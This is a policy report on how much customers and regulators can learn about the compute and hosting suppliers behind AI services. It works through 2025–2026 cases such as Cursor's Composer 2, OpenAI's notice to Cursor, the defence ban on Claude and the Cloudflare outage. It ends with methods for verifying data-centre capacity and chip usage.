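Even then, Sentry's customers would have little time to act. Only Sentry has a contract with Anthropic, so a customer who disliked the new host would have to persuade Sentry to object within its 15 days. This falls short of the arrangement the European Data Protection Board described, in which the processor keeps the customer informed about the whole chain. A careful customer could ask Sentry to commit in its contract to forwarding such notices the day it receives them.

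### What developers must document under the AI Act

Unlike the GDPR, which covers only personal data, the EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and the models behind them whether or not they handle personal data. Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation that regulators can ask to see, and to give information to companies that build the model into their own AI systems, such as the hospital's software vendor. Annex XI sets out the minimum contents of the documentation, and Annex XII the minimum information for those companies. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while models already on the market by then have until August 2027. Open-source models are largely exempt unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

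The table shows the entries that concern computing and hosting.

| Entry | Regulators (Annex XI) | Companies building on the model (Annex XII) |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | Yes | No |
| Training time | Yes | No |
| Energy use | Yes | No |
| Infrastructure and tools needed to build the model into a product | Yes | Yes |
| Outside hardware and software that the model works with | No | Yes, where applicable |
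| Methods of distribution | Yes | Yes |
| Owner of the machines that trained the model | No | No |
| Company and site that run the model for customers | No | No |

The hospital's vendor therefore learns what it needs to connect to the model, but not how much computing went into it. The entry on distribution might show that Amazon's cloud offers the model. The vendor would then know where it could buy access, but if it had bought access directly from the developer, it would still not know whose machines handled its requests.

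The European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to help developers meet these duties. Its transparency chapter contains a standard form that shows whether each entry is meant for the Commission's AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. The form covers compute in more detail than the annexes do, including how the developer measured it, but only regulators can receive those figures. Companies building on the model can learn what hardware they need to use it. Those that reach a model over the internet, as the hospital's vendor does, need no special hardware, so they would learn almost nothing about the host from this entry.

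Under Article 53, the hospital gets neither set of documents if it only uses the finished program. It could ask the vendor to share what the developer provided, but that would not include the host's name unless the developer had disclosed more than the required minimum.

### What developers publish voluntarily

Developers could publish the rest voluntarily. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined how much 13 of them published. The index scores each company out of 100 for what it discloses about how it builds its main model, what the model can do, and how it distributes the model and monitors its use. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

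The fall is probably due in part to changes in the index, which added questions and covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Those changes are a weaker explanation for the low scores on compute. Training compute, training data and the effects of models after release were among the subjects on which companies published least. Ten of the 13 companies gave none of the main figures on energy use, carbon emissions or water use.

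The index's compute questions cover the amount of computing used to build the model, the hardware and who provided it. A developer could answer all of them without telling the hospital which company runs the model now. Companies also earn points for publishing information, whether or not anyone has verified it.

### Suppliers and terms that stay off the lists

Sub-processor lists usually omit contracts for training. If Anthropic trains the next version of Claude in a data centre that receives no customer's personal data, Article 28 does not require it to name the data centre's owner. Such a contract could still matter to customers. Anthropic treats its compute as a shared resource, so if the owner withdrew the machines, Anthropic might move training to the machines that had been answering customers' requests.

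The lists also omit capacity. Amazon's entry on Anthropic's list would look the same whether Anthropic rented one server or the nearly one gigawatt of new capacity it expects from Amazon by the end of 2026. A customer cannot tell which host runs most of the workload, so it cannot judge which host's failure would affect it most. The lists leave out prices, end dates and cancellation rights too. Even if SpaceX were on Anthropic's list, customers would not learn from its entry that SpaceX could take back its machines on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

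The lists also omit landlords who never handle personal data. Once the Texas site opens, Anthropic might have to list Lambda if Lambda can access customers' data, but probably not Hut 8 or Nvidia.

Some customers have no right under the GDPR to a list of sub-processors. For example, an engineering firm might give Claude confidential engine drawings that contain no personal data. Anthropic's contract commits it to protecting all the data customers submit, but it has to announce new sub-processors only if they will handle personal data. The firm can read the public web page, but it would have to negotiate a right to know every host that might hold its drawings.

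## Cases in which customers needed to know the supplier

A host's name is useful to a customer only if the customer can act on it. Five cases from 2025 and 2026 show what customers needed to know about the suppliers behind an AI service. In some cases, the customers already knew the suppliers' names but lacked something else they needed.

The cases that became public are not a representative sample. Programmers examine popular coding tools closely, governments announce their orders, and many people notice a large outage. If a small vendor moved its customers' requests to a cheaper host, the public would probably never hear of it, even if the move did harm. The cases can therefore show how missing information matters, but not how often it does.

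### Composer 2 and its base model

Cursor is a tool for writing code with AI. Its users can choose Cursor's own models or those from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, so Cursor competes with companies it depends on. In March 2026 it launched a coding model called Composer 2 without saying that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and train it further.

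eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that users spotted references to Kimi and pressed Cursor for an explanation. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Kimi employees who had examined the model. Both accounts may be true. Lee Robinson of Cursor then confirmed the link, but said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 had gone into the base model. That figure is Cursor's own.

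Moonshot identified the host in the same exchange, saying that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks AI as part of an authorised commercial partnership. The Decoder describes Fireworks as Cursor's "inference partner", so Fireworks probably also ran Composer 2 for Cursor's users.

Customers needed different information depending on their concerns. A firm afraid of sending its code to China needed to know the host, because Fireworks could run a copy of the model without sending anything to Moonshot. If a firm refused to use Chinese models at all, perhaps because it feared hidden flaws from their training, it needed to know the base model. The first firm could have found Fireworks on a sub-processor list, but the list would have left out Moonshot, which supplied a model and did not need to handle anyone's data.

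The second firm might have learned about Kimi through Moonshot's licence. According to BestHub's *Is Cursor's Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?*, the licence requires commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in revenue to display the name "Kimi K2.5" prominently. BestHub wrongly compares the revenue threshold with Cursor's valuation, but Cursor's revenue was also far above it. Cursor's agreement through Fireworks may have replaced the display requirement. If Cursor had displayed the name anyway, its customers would have known about Kimi at the launch, much as users of a Chinese chatbot can see which filed model it uses.

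Once customers knew the base model, they could pick another model from Cursor's menu. The base model may matter more in future. Two committees of the US House of Representatives later investigated American companies' use of Chinese models, and Cursor told them it would explore phasing these models out, according to UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*, which relays a CNBC report. The committees also proposed banning Chinese models from work on federal contracts. A contractor would then need to know the base model of every AI tool its staff used for that work.

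### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

Cursor's customers could learn without a registry that OpenAI was one of its suppliers, but they did not know the terms on which OpenAI could stop supplying it.

In April 2026 Cursor announced a partnership with SpaceX that gave SpaceX the option to buy it for $60 billion. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout* reports that SpaceX used the option in June and completed the purchase in August. Two weeks later, on 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor and proposed 12 November as the last day. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explained that its contract allowed it to cancel for a limited time after Cursor changed owners. OpenAI said it could not trust SpaceX to respect its terms of service because Elon Musk's companies had broken them before.

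The notice gave customers 76 days. If they had known about the cancellation clause in April, when SpaceX's option became public, they would have had about seven months to prepare. They could also have guessed at the risk without seeing the contract, because in June 2025 Anthropic had restricted another coding tool, Windsurf, in its access to Claude amid reports that OpenAI might buy it, according to AI Central's *Access Revoked*.

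According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*, customers could keep using OpenAI's models by connecting their own OpenAI account to Cursor with an API key, or by getting access through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. But Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*, warned that a personal key would not restore every feature, because some relied on access through Cursor itself. The damage would probably have been limited anyway. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models served about 5% of user traffic, and Anthropic promised more compute for Claude in Cursor.

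The cut-off never happened. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that OpenAI extended Cursor's access on 12 November without setting a new deadline. On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed Cursor to Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agreement covers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model. Customers who relied on Cursor for access to future OpenAI models had still been affected, because OpenAI had said in August that it would not supply Cursor with any.

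OpenAI said that the new agreement contains stronger protections for its models and their outputs, but neither company has published the details or the price, so customers still don't know when OpenAI may leave. Those who had rebuilt their work around another model by November had gone to that trouble to prepare for an exit that didn't happen. They could have used a record of the exit clause to learn what OpenAI was allowed to do, but not to predict whether OpenAI would do it.

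### Finding Claude in defence supply chains

In 2026, many American defence contractors had to find out whether their software contained Claude. Anthropic had refused to let the US defence department, which the government now calls the Department of War, use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 3 March, the department's head, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, including the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). The department then ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

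The FASCSA ban applies to companies through a standard contract clause, which forbids them to use a banned product "as part of the performance of the contract". It is unclear how much that covers. National Law Review asks whether it would include an accounting program that runs on Claude, or a company-wide tool that contains Claude. It suggests that some contractors may remove Anthropic's products entirely to be safe.

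Contractors also received requests to certify that they did not use Claude. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that they may have to identify direct and indirect use, report it to the government and stop it if told to. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the government can also exclude a supplier at the subcontractor level, so subcontractors have the same problem.

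The designation was public, but no public record showed every product that contained Claude. A contractor could reasonably start with its vendors' sub-processor lists, and would have found Anthropic on those of Sentry and Sanity. But a vendor whose tool sent Claude no personal data might not have listed Anthropic. In a tool like Cursor, where each programmer can choose Claude from a menu, the contractor also had to check what its staff had selected. For everything else it had to ask its vendors, and any errors in their answers could make its own certificate wrong.

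A contractor that found Claude could turn it off, as Microsoft allows in Copilot, or replace the software. Whether it had to do so depended partly on the courts:

- On 27 August, a federal court in California set aside the designation under the second law. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that the judge called it "unlawful retaliation".
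- On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one, so the ban on contractors remained. The ban covers work for the defence department, not the whole government, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) points out.
- On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).
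- On 18 November, the government asked the court to refuse, as Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports.

The full court had not decided by 20 November whether to take the case. Morse (2026) argued that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it probably would. Until the full court rules, it would be a mistake for a contractor to rely only on the August judgment.

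The appeals court disagreed with the California court mainly because the two laws are worded differently. FASCSA covers the risk that a supplier may "manipulate" a product, and the majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive. National Law Review warns that the same reasoning could apply to any online service that can cut off a customer for not paying. If so, contractors may one day have to search their supply chains for many other companies.

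### One outage, two AI services

On 18 November 2025, a fault at the network company Cloudflare blocked many users from ChatGPT and Claude for several hours. Cloudflare handles traffic between users and websites and filters out attacks, but it doesn't run either model. A change to one of its databases doubled the size of a file it uses to detect automated visitors, and the software that read the file crashed.

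Customers who kept ChatGPT as a backup for Claude could have lost both at once. To avoid this, they needed to know that both services used Cloudflare and that neither website would work without it. Information about the shared supplier was at least partly available, since Anthropic had named Cloudflare on its sub-processor list in July 2024. But customers could not find out that both websites depended on Cloudflare to work, because a sub-processor list does not show what would stop if a supplier failed.

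A customer who understood the risk could have arranged a second route to Claude, for instance through Amazon's cloud. That would probably have helped on 18 November, but Amazon had a large outage of its own four weeks earlier. The safest backup would have shared no important supplier with the main service, and a customer can hardly confirm that from lists of supplier names.

### The gas turbines at Colossus

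Colossus, the data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, was controversial long before Anthropic rented it. Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, had brought in portable gas turbines because the local grid could not supply enough power in time. In June 2025 the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, said it intended to sue, arguing that xAI was running turbines without the required air permits and polluting mostly Black neighbourhoods nearby. xAI said it was complying with the law. The next month the county health department gave the company a permit for 15 turbines.

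A customer with environmental commitments needed to know which site Anthropic was using. The announcement of the SpaceX deal named Colossus 1, and xAI's *Grok Voice 3.0*, a page that also lists older company news, names it too. Anyone could then connect Anthropic to the dispute in Memphis, which would not have been possible if the announcement had mentioned only rented capacity in the United States.

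Customers could complain to Anthropic or stop using Claude. Buying Claude through Amazon might have kept their own requests away from Colossus, but it would have done little to improve the air in Memphis, because Anthropic could have used the freed capacity for other customers' requests. In this case, the information was more useful for public pressure than for choosing a supplier.

### The case for telling customers more

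Continuity planning is the best-supported reason for customers to know the supplier. Customers of a coding tool can prepare for the loss of a model if they know how much notice its developer must give. Customers with a backup service need to know whether it depends on the same suppliers as the main one. Such planning matters more to a hospital that must test a new model before doctors can use it than to someone who can switch models from a menu.

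Data location also matters, but customers often need less detail about it. A European hospital may need to know which country a host will process its patients' notes in and whether the host's staff can read them, but it rarely needs the street address. The Composer 2 case also shows that customers can infer little about where their data goes from the country where a model was developed.

It is harder for customers to see when several AI companies rely on the same supplier. SpaceX supplies compute to Anthropic and Google, and now to Reflection, an American startup that develops open-weight models. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that Reflection will pay $150 million a month through 2029 for chips in the Colossus 2 data centre, and that either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice after the first three months. Anthropic also rents capacity there. A company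 that switched from Claude to a Reflection model might therefore still depend on SpaceX. That dependence may be limited, because Axios describes Reflection's capacity as being for training. If SpaceX withdrew it, Reflection's next model might be late, but people could keep running its existing ones.

Customers might also care about conflicts of interest. SpaceX, for example, owns Grok Build, which offers Claude and OpenAI's models alongside SpaceX's own Grok. A programmer who asks the tool to choose a model might want to know that SpaceX profits more if it chooses Grok. Truell said Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure", and then OpenAI gave notice because it distrusted Cursor's new owner. Ownership is often public, though, so customers can notice such a conflict without seeing a whole contract.

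### The case for keeping contracts confidential

Site security is a good reason to hide which customers depend on which building, as it is with the DORA registers, but a weaker reason to hide that the building exists. The location of Colossus is already public, and Hut 8 has told investors where it is building Beacon Point. A register could keep secret which customers use which site and still give the country or region.

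Companies also have trade secrets to protect. Cursor might have preferred to hide its base model because a competitor could start from the same model and copy its approach. But users and Moonshot's staff could find traces of Kimi in the product, so secrecy gave Cursor little protection. Prices, chip configurations and methods of sharing machines between customers are harder to discover, and few customers need to know them.

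Bargaining power is a better argument for secrecy about exit dates. If cloud companies could see that a small developer's main contract was about to end, they could demand a higher price. Anthropic published the notice terms of its SpaceX deal and still found suppliers, but it has many suppliers and access to enormous amounts of money. A startup with one host would be in a weaker position, but it could tell customers that they would receive at least 90 days' warning without disclosing when the contract ends.

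Publishing prices and capacity could also help the few large cloud companies coordinate. Each could match the others' prices without making an agreement that an antitrust authority could prosecute. Publishing the names of hosts carries less of this risk, and OpenAI already publishes the names of six.

The defence case also raises a non-commercial objection. A complete record of who uses Claude would have helped contractors comply, but it would also have helped the government enforce a ban that one court considered unlawful retaliation under a parallel law. A supplier in a political dispute might reasonably fear such a record, and so might its customers if the government treated them as suspect for choosing that supplier.

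### Full entries for regulators, reduced entries for buyers

A common compromise is to give regulators everything and buyers a shorter version. For compute and hosting contracts, the shorter version might name the companies, the model and the country but omit the site, capacity, price and exit terms. The table applies this to the five cases, assuming that the register covers every company involved and that they all report honestly.

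| Case | What customers lacked | Full entry for regulators | Reduced entry for buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | The base model | Shows it only if the form asks for it | Same |
| OpenAI and Cursor | OpenAI's right to cancel after a change of owner | Shows the right and the notice period | Shows only that OpenAI supplies Cursor |
| Defence contractors | Which products contain Claude | Shows them | Shows them, but not whether staff use Claude on defence work |
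| Cloudflare outage | That both services would fail together | Shows the shared supplier, but perhaps not its importance | Same |
| Colossus | The site, until the companies named it | Shows Colossus among Anthropic's sites | Shows only "United States" |

The reduced entry works best for the defence contractors, who mainly needed names. It would not have helped Cursor's customers, because it leaves out the only part of the contract that could have warned them. It would also have left out Colossus, although the companies chose to reveal it.

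Registry entries would help customers more, without revealing prices, if they named the base model, stated the shortest notice a supplier can give before leaving, and marked any supplier whose failure would stop the service. Companies that objected to publishing notice periods could give them in confidence to customers who had signed a contract. Customers would still need time to act on the information. Anthropic's data-processing terms allow 15 days for objections, which would be too short to replace an important supplier.

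Buyers would also depend on the regulator to act on information they could not see. A regulator that read OpenAI's contract in April could have worked out that SpaceX's option put some of Cursor's service at risk, but it might have had no duty or even permission to warn Cursor's customers. Europe's bank supervisors plan to pass on some warnings about critical technology suppliers, but only to banks. A register would need a similar rule for other customers, or they might never learn what its most useful entries contain.

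The compromise also depends on companies being able to show the government everything safely. In the defence case, the government was both the customer and the party trying to remove Anthropic from its supply chain. A register that gave the defence department full entries would have given it a list of Anthropic's customers, including many that did no defence work. The law would therefore have to specify which officials could read the register and for what purpose, as well as what companies must put in it.

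## How far computing capacity can be checked

A register of compute contracts would be of little use if companies could enter whatever they liked. Outsiders can check some entries, because large data centres are hard to hide and their cooling equipment indicates roughly how much computing they can do. It is much harder to find out who is using the machines and for what.

### Why compute is easier to check than data or code

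*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons why a government that wants to keep track of AI should watch compute. Training a leading model is detectable because it takes thousands of chips in a large building that draws a lot of electricity. The owner of a chip can stop others from using it, which is harder with a file because anyone who has a copy can make more. People can count chips and look up their speeds. Only a few companies make the best chips.

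The table gives the ratings from the paper, which are the authors' judgements, not measurements.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others can detect it | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Owners can keep people out | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| People can measure it | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Few companies supply it | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

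The largest sites remain easy to detect in 2026, but many model hosts are not. Sastry and colleagues warn that a single copy of a model needs so little compute that the machines running it are extremely difficult to find. A neocloud that served a hospital's software vendor from one room of a shared building would not stand out on a satellite image. Training may also depend less on huge buildings in future. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on machines spread across continents and linked at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are small by current standards.

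Control over access helps with checking because a supplier can refuse customers who won't accept inspections. Egan and Heim argued that a supplier keeps this control over chips it rents out but loses most of it over chips it sells. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that a few large distributors supply many small resellers around the world. US export rules do not make Nvidia responsible for a reseller's actions unless Nvidia knows that the reseller plans to divert the chips. Those rules also did not directly cover cloud access in July 2026.

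The supply of chips was highly concentrated when Sastry and colleagues wrote. They put Nvidia's share of the market for designing data-centre GPUs at more than 90%, and the Taiwanese company TSMC's share of contract manufacturing of advanced chips at about 90% in 2020. The Nvidia figure excludes accelerators that aren't GPUs, such as Google's TPUs and Cerebras's chips. Ansari thinks that manufacturing will become less concentrated, and that governments have limited time to have controls built into chips. A register of hosting contracts would in any case need reports from firms much further down the supply chain, which are more varied, as Anthropic's suppliers show.

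Computing power may be harder to check than Sastry and colleagues suggested when they wrote that it "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". At Colossus 2, SpaceX's newer data centre in Memphis, the owner and outside researchers gave capacity figures that differed by a factor of about three.

### Satellite images and power data

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, estimates the capacity of large data centres from satellite and aerial photographs. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes the method. Researchers measure the chillers and cooling towers in the photographs, work out how much power the machines inside can use without overheating, and compare the result with permits and the company's own statements. The method does not require co-operation from anyone at the site, and Epoch AI already uses it routinely.

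On 17 January 2026 Elon Musk announced on X that Colossus 2 was operational, calling it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world". Two days later Epoch AI replied that it probably would not reach a gigawatt until May. The site lacked the cooling to run 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs at full power, even in winter. ITC.ua's *Илон Маск снова преувеличил* (2026), which reproduces both posts, puts the cooling at only 350 megawatts. It took the story from Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, so the two articles count as one report.

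SpaceX's prospectus later supported Epoch AI's findings. Epoch AI's page *Colossus 2*, last updated on 12 August 2026, quotes what SpaceX told investors about the site. The first cluster had about 110,000 GB200 processors and about 210 megawatts of "compute power", and the second had 110,000 GB300 processors and 220 megawatts. An expansion was to add at least 220,000 more processors and over 400 megawatts. Epoch AI believes only the first cluster was running in January.

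Some of the disagreement about such sites comes from the units. For Colossus 2 in June 2026, a reader could find or calculate any of these figures:

- About 830 megawatts for the GPU servers, which is what Epoch AI thinks SpaceX means by "compute power".
- 946 megawatts of IT power, which covers all the computing equipment and so presumably adds networking and storage.
- About 1,230 megawatts for the whole site with its cooling, since a data centre typically needs about 1.3 times its IT power.

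The table applies the same factor of 1.3 to Epoch AI's other estimates. The last column gives the number of Nvidia H100s, an older GPU, that would do the same work as the chips.

| Date | IT power | Whole site, at 1.3 times IT power | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 January 2026 | 239 MW | About 310 MW | 278,000 |
| 6 April 2026 | 490 MW | About 640 MW | 556,000 |
| 15 June 2026 | 946 MW | About 1,230 MW | 1,112,000 |
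| 25 February 2027 (forecast) | 1,531 MW | About 1,990 MW | 1,824,000 |

Even if Musk meant the whole site, he claimed about three times as much power as Epoch AI now estimates for January, a gap too large for the choice of unit to explain.

Epoch AI has been better at measuring equipment already in place than at predicting when more would arrive. It first expected Colossus 2 to pass a gigawatt in February 2026, then revised that to May. According to the estimates in the table, the site passed that mark between early April and mid-June.

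The figure of 946 megawatts is also only partly independent, because it seems to come from SpaceX's prospectus, with an allowance for equipment other than servers. Epoch AI calculated that the site's cooling equipment could support about 850 megawatts of IT power, and its power supply about 900. The estimates differ by only about 10%, so SpaceX very probably did build the expansion.

Anthropic put the capacity of Colossus 1, SpaceX's older Memphis site, at more than 300 megawatts, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* estimates 340 megawatts of IT power. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, estimated the site's power supply at about 500 megawatts by counting 12 gas turbines on satellite images, at about 16.5 megawatts each, and adding 300 megawatts from the grid. If the site needs 1.3 times its IT power, it would need about 440 megawatts. The figures are compatible because operators normally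 want some power in reserve, but a count of turbines gives only an upper limit on computing capacity.

Power suppliers can also reveal what a data centre's owner has not announced. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* used information from Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which supplies the turbines. In the second half of 2025, Solaris had about 460 megawatts running or under construction for xAI and expected to have more than 1,100 megawatts running by the second quarter of 2027. Readers could tell from these figures that xAI was planning a very large site, but not when the chips would arrive.

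People who live near data centres can use the same images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that the energy these sites need affects local communities and the environment. According to Cleanview, aerial photographs of Colossus 1 at one point showed 35 gas turbines, although the original permit was for 15.

Power data are much less useful for smaller jobs. Ansari cites BLOOM, a language model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, or less than a five-thousandth of the IT power at Colossus 2. Judged by electricity use alone, training also looks much like other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often people monitoring power use would mistake one for the other.

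The estimates can also be out of date. Epoch AI notes that updates are intermittent because they depend on new company filings or images. Its August page on Colossus 2 relied on high-resolution images no newer than 23 June.

Above all, the images do not identify the users. Epoch AI lists Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceX's AI business as users of Colossus 2, but it learned this from announcements and press reports. If SpaceX reassigned a hall from Anthropic to Reflection, the images would not show the change, because the chillers on the roof would look the same.

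### Serial numbers and location checks

Somebody usually has to go inside a building to find out which chips are there. Avellar and Grunewald describe ten methods for enforcing US export controls that they think the government could introduce within about a year. Their ratings of how well each method works are based on their own judgement, not tests.

On-site inspection is rated highly effective and is already in use. The inspector picks a random sample of chips and compares their serial numbers with the records of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency. This works only if the owner lets the inspector in and BIS knows which chips should be there. BIS's export records show what a company has received over the years, but not what a particular site holds now. Only data centres abroad with a special authorisation to receive chips must keep inventory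 logs and report twice a year.

A 2026 criminal case illustrates how an inspection can go wrong. US prosecutors allege that three men connected with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle servers to China. The men allegedly replaced the servers with non-working dummies carrying the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check people's credentials and make sure the machines run. A stronger test is to have a working chip identify itself using the secret key its maker stored inside it.

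BIS could check chips without sending inspectors by choosing some at random and giving their owners 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy or consulate. An owner whose chip was secretly in another country would struggle to meet the deadline. Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption for honest owners, who already replace faulty chips. A study of 1,056 GPUs found a replacement rate of about 0.45% a year. However, nobody has tried such a scheme for export controls, and BIS would first need a central register of chips and their owners.

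A chip can also help to prove its own location:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip an unpredictable message.
2. The chip signs the message with its secret key, which shows that this particular chip has answered.
3. The server measures how long the answer took.
4. Since no signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, the delay sets a maximum distance. A chip that answers within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away.

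Signals travel through real networks more slowly than light in a vacuum, so the estimate is rough, but using several servers can narrow it. A dishonest owner could interfere with the connection, or an attacker could take over one of the servers, but Avellar and Grunewald still rate the method as highly effective.

Researchers have built a rudimentary prototype of location checks for Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own version, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. The Chip Security Act, which would make location checks compulsory for exported chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. The method works only if the chip maker updates the chip's software and the owner keeps the chip connected. It does not work while a chip is in a crate or a warehouse.

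Estimates of the cost differ. Avellar and Grunewald give less than $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Ansari cites the same study by Brass and Aarne but gives less than $1 million for setup and maintenance over several years. Both estimates are far below the cost of the chips.

Location checks could help a European hospital that wants its patients' notes to stay in Europe. A host could show that all the chips it claims to have in its European data centre are there. The hospital would still need evidence that its requests went to those chips and not to others the host runs elsewhere.

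### Auditing bills and allocations

Heim and colleagues consider it very difficult or impossible for customers to falsify the billing records on which KYC schemes would rely. An auditor could use them to estimate how much computation a customer has done, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP):

**FLOP = accelerators × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds**

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves. It is always below 100% because chips wait for data and for one another, and sometimes break down.

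Suppose a developer rents 10,000 accelerators for 30 days, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, so the chips could perform at most 2.59 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The table shows what they would perform at more realistic rates.

| Utilisation | Computation over 30 days | Compared with 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.78 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Below |
| 40% | 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Just above |
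| 50% | 1.30 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Above |

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. In this example, the training run exceeds the threshold if utilisation is above about 38.6%. The contract doesn't give the utilisation, so a regulator could not tell from it whether the model exceeds the threshold.

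At 40% utilisation, the run would fall below the threshold if the developer stopped two days early or used 2,000 of the chips to serve customers. The bill might not change, because a customer who reserves chips normally pays for them whether or not they are busy.

Even a chip's peak speed can be disputed, because chips work faster when they handle numbers less precisely. On Nvidia's recent GPUs, halving the bits used for each number roughly doubles the peak speed. An auditor who assumed the wrong number format could easily overestimate the peak by a factor of two.

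Heim and colleagues distinguish between the computation a customer could have done with its allocation and an estimate based on measurements of the machines. To make that estimate, a provider might read the chips' counters, track their memory traffic or measure their power use. These measurements show whether the machines were busy, though power does not rise in exact proportion to the work. The estimate is still only a maximum for any one training run, because some of the operations may belong to other jobs.

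In the procedure that Avellar and Grunewald propose, the cloud company carries out nearly every step. It collects the logs and bills, applies the formula, adds up each customer's jobs, checks the total against the hours it billed, and reports to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year. This would work well against a customer who lied about its usage, but much less well if the provider owned part of the customer or was training a model of its own. Avellar and Grunewald call the method novel and rate its effectiveness as medium. The records exist, but the US has neither an accreditation system for such auditors nor a limit on cloud computing for them to enforce.

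The records also cover only one provider, so an audit would miss any training that the developer had done elsewhere.

Chips could perhaps count their own operations for an auditor. The H100 already has performance counters, but Ansari explains that Nvidia designed them to help programmers find faults, not to resist tampering. One proposal would scatter 10,000 small security circuits across each chip, taking up less than 1% of its area, but nobody has built a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such a system, and that it would take another four years to spread widely enough.

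Ansari notes that the EU, the UK and the US have all relied on developers to report their own compute, without an independent technical way to check the figures. An audit could make a real difference for developers who rent 10,000 chips. At the largest sites, the owner and larger tenants clearly have enough compute to cross the 10²⁵ threshold, so a regulator would need to know what they were using it for. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, for example, can do 2.2 × 10²¹ operations per second at 8-bit precision. At 40% utilisation, the whole site would reach 10²⁵ operations in just over three hours.

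### Telling training from other work

Cloud companies can use workload classification to try to answer that question without opening the customer's files. Training a very large model keeps thousands of chips busy at a steady rate, with regular patterns of data exchange between them and little internet traffic. A model serving customers receives requests and sends answers all day. Cloud companies can look for these differences in data about power, network traffic and chip activity. In interviews with Heim and colleagues, six providers said that companies like theirs often collect such data already to make their services run better.

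The best-known test used a public Massachusetts Institute of Technology dataset of more than 3,000 jobs run on accelerators. Programs trained on it reached 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues say the programs distinguished between AI jobs that used ten different model designs, which is not quite the same as distinguishing training from serving customers. Ansari, however, presents the result as accuracy in identifying AI training.

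Heim and colleagues give several reasons to expect worse results in a commercial data centre. The researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, so the software and data were unusually uniform, and they used few types and sizes of machine. Ansari says that nobody had systematically tested what happens when a customer tries to disguise its work, and considers the method ready only where customers co-operate.

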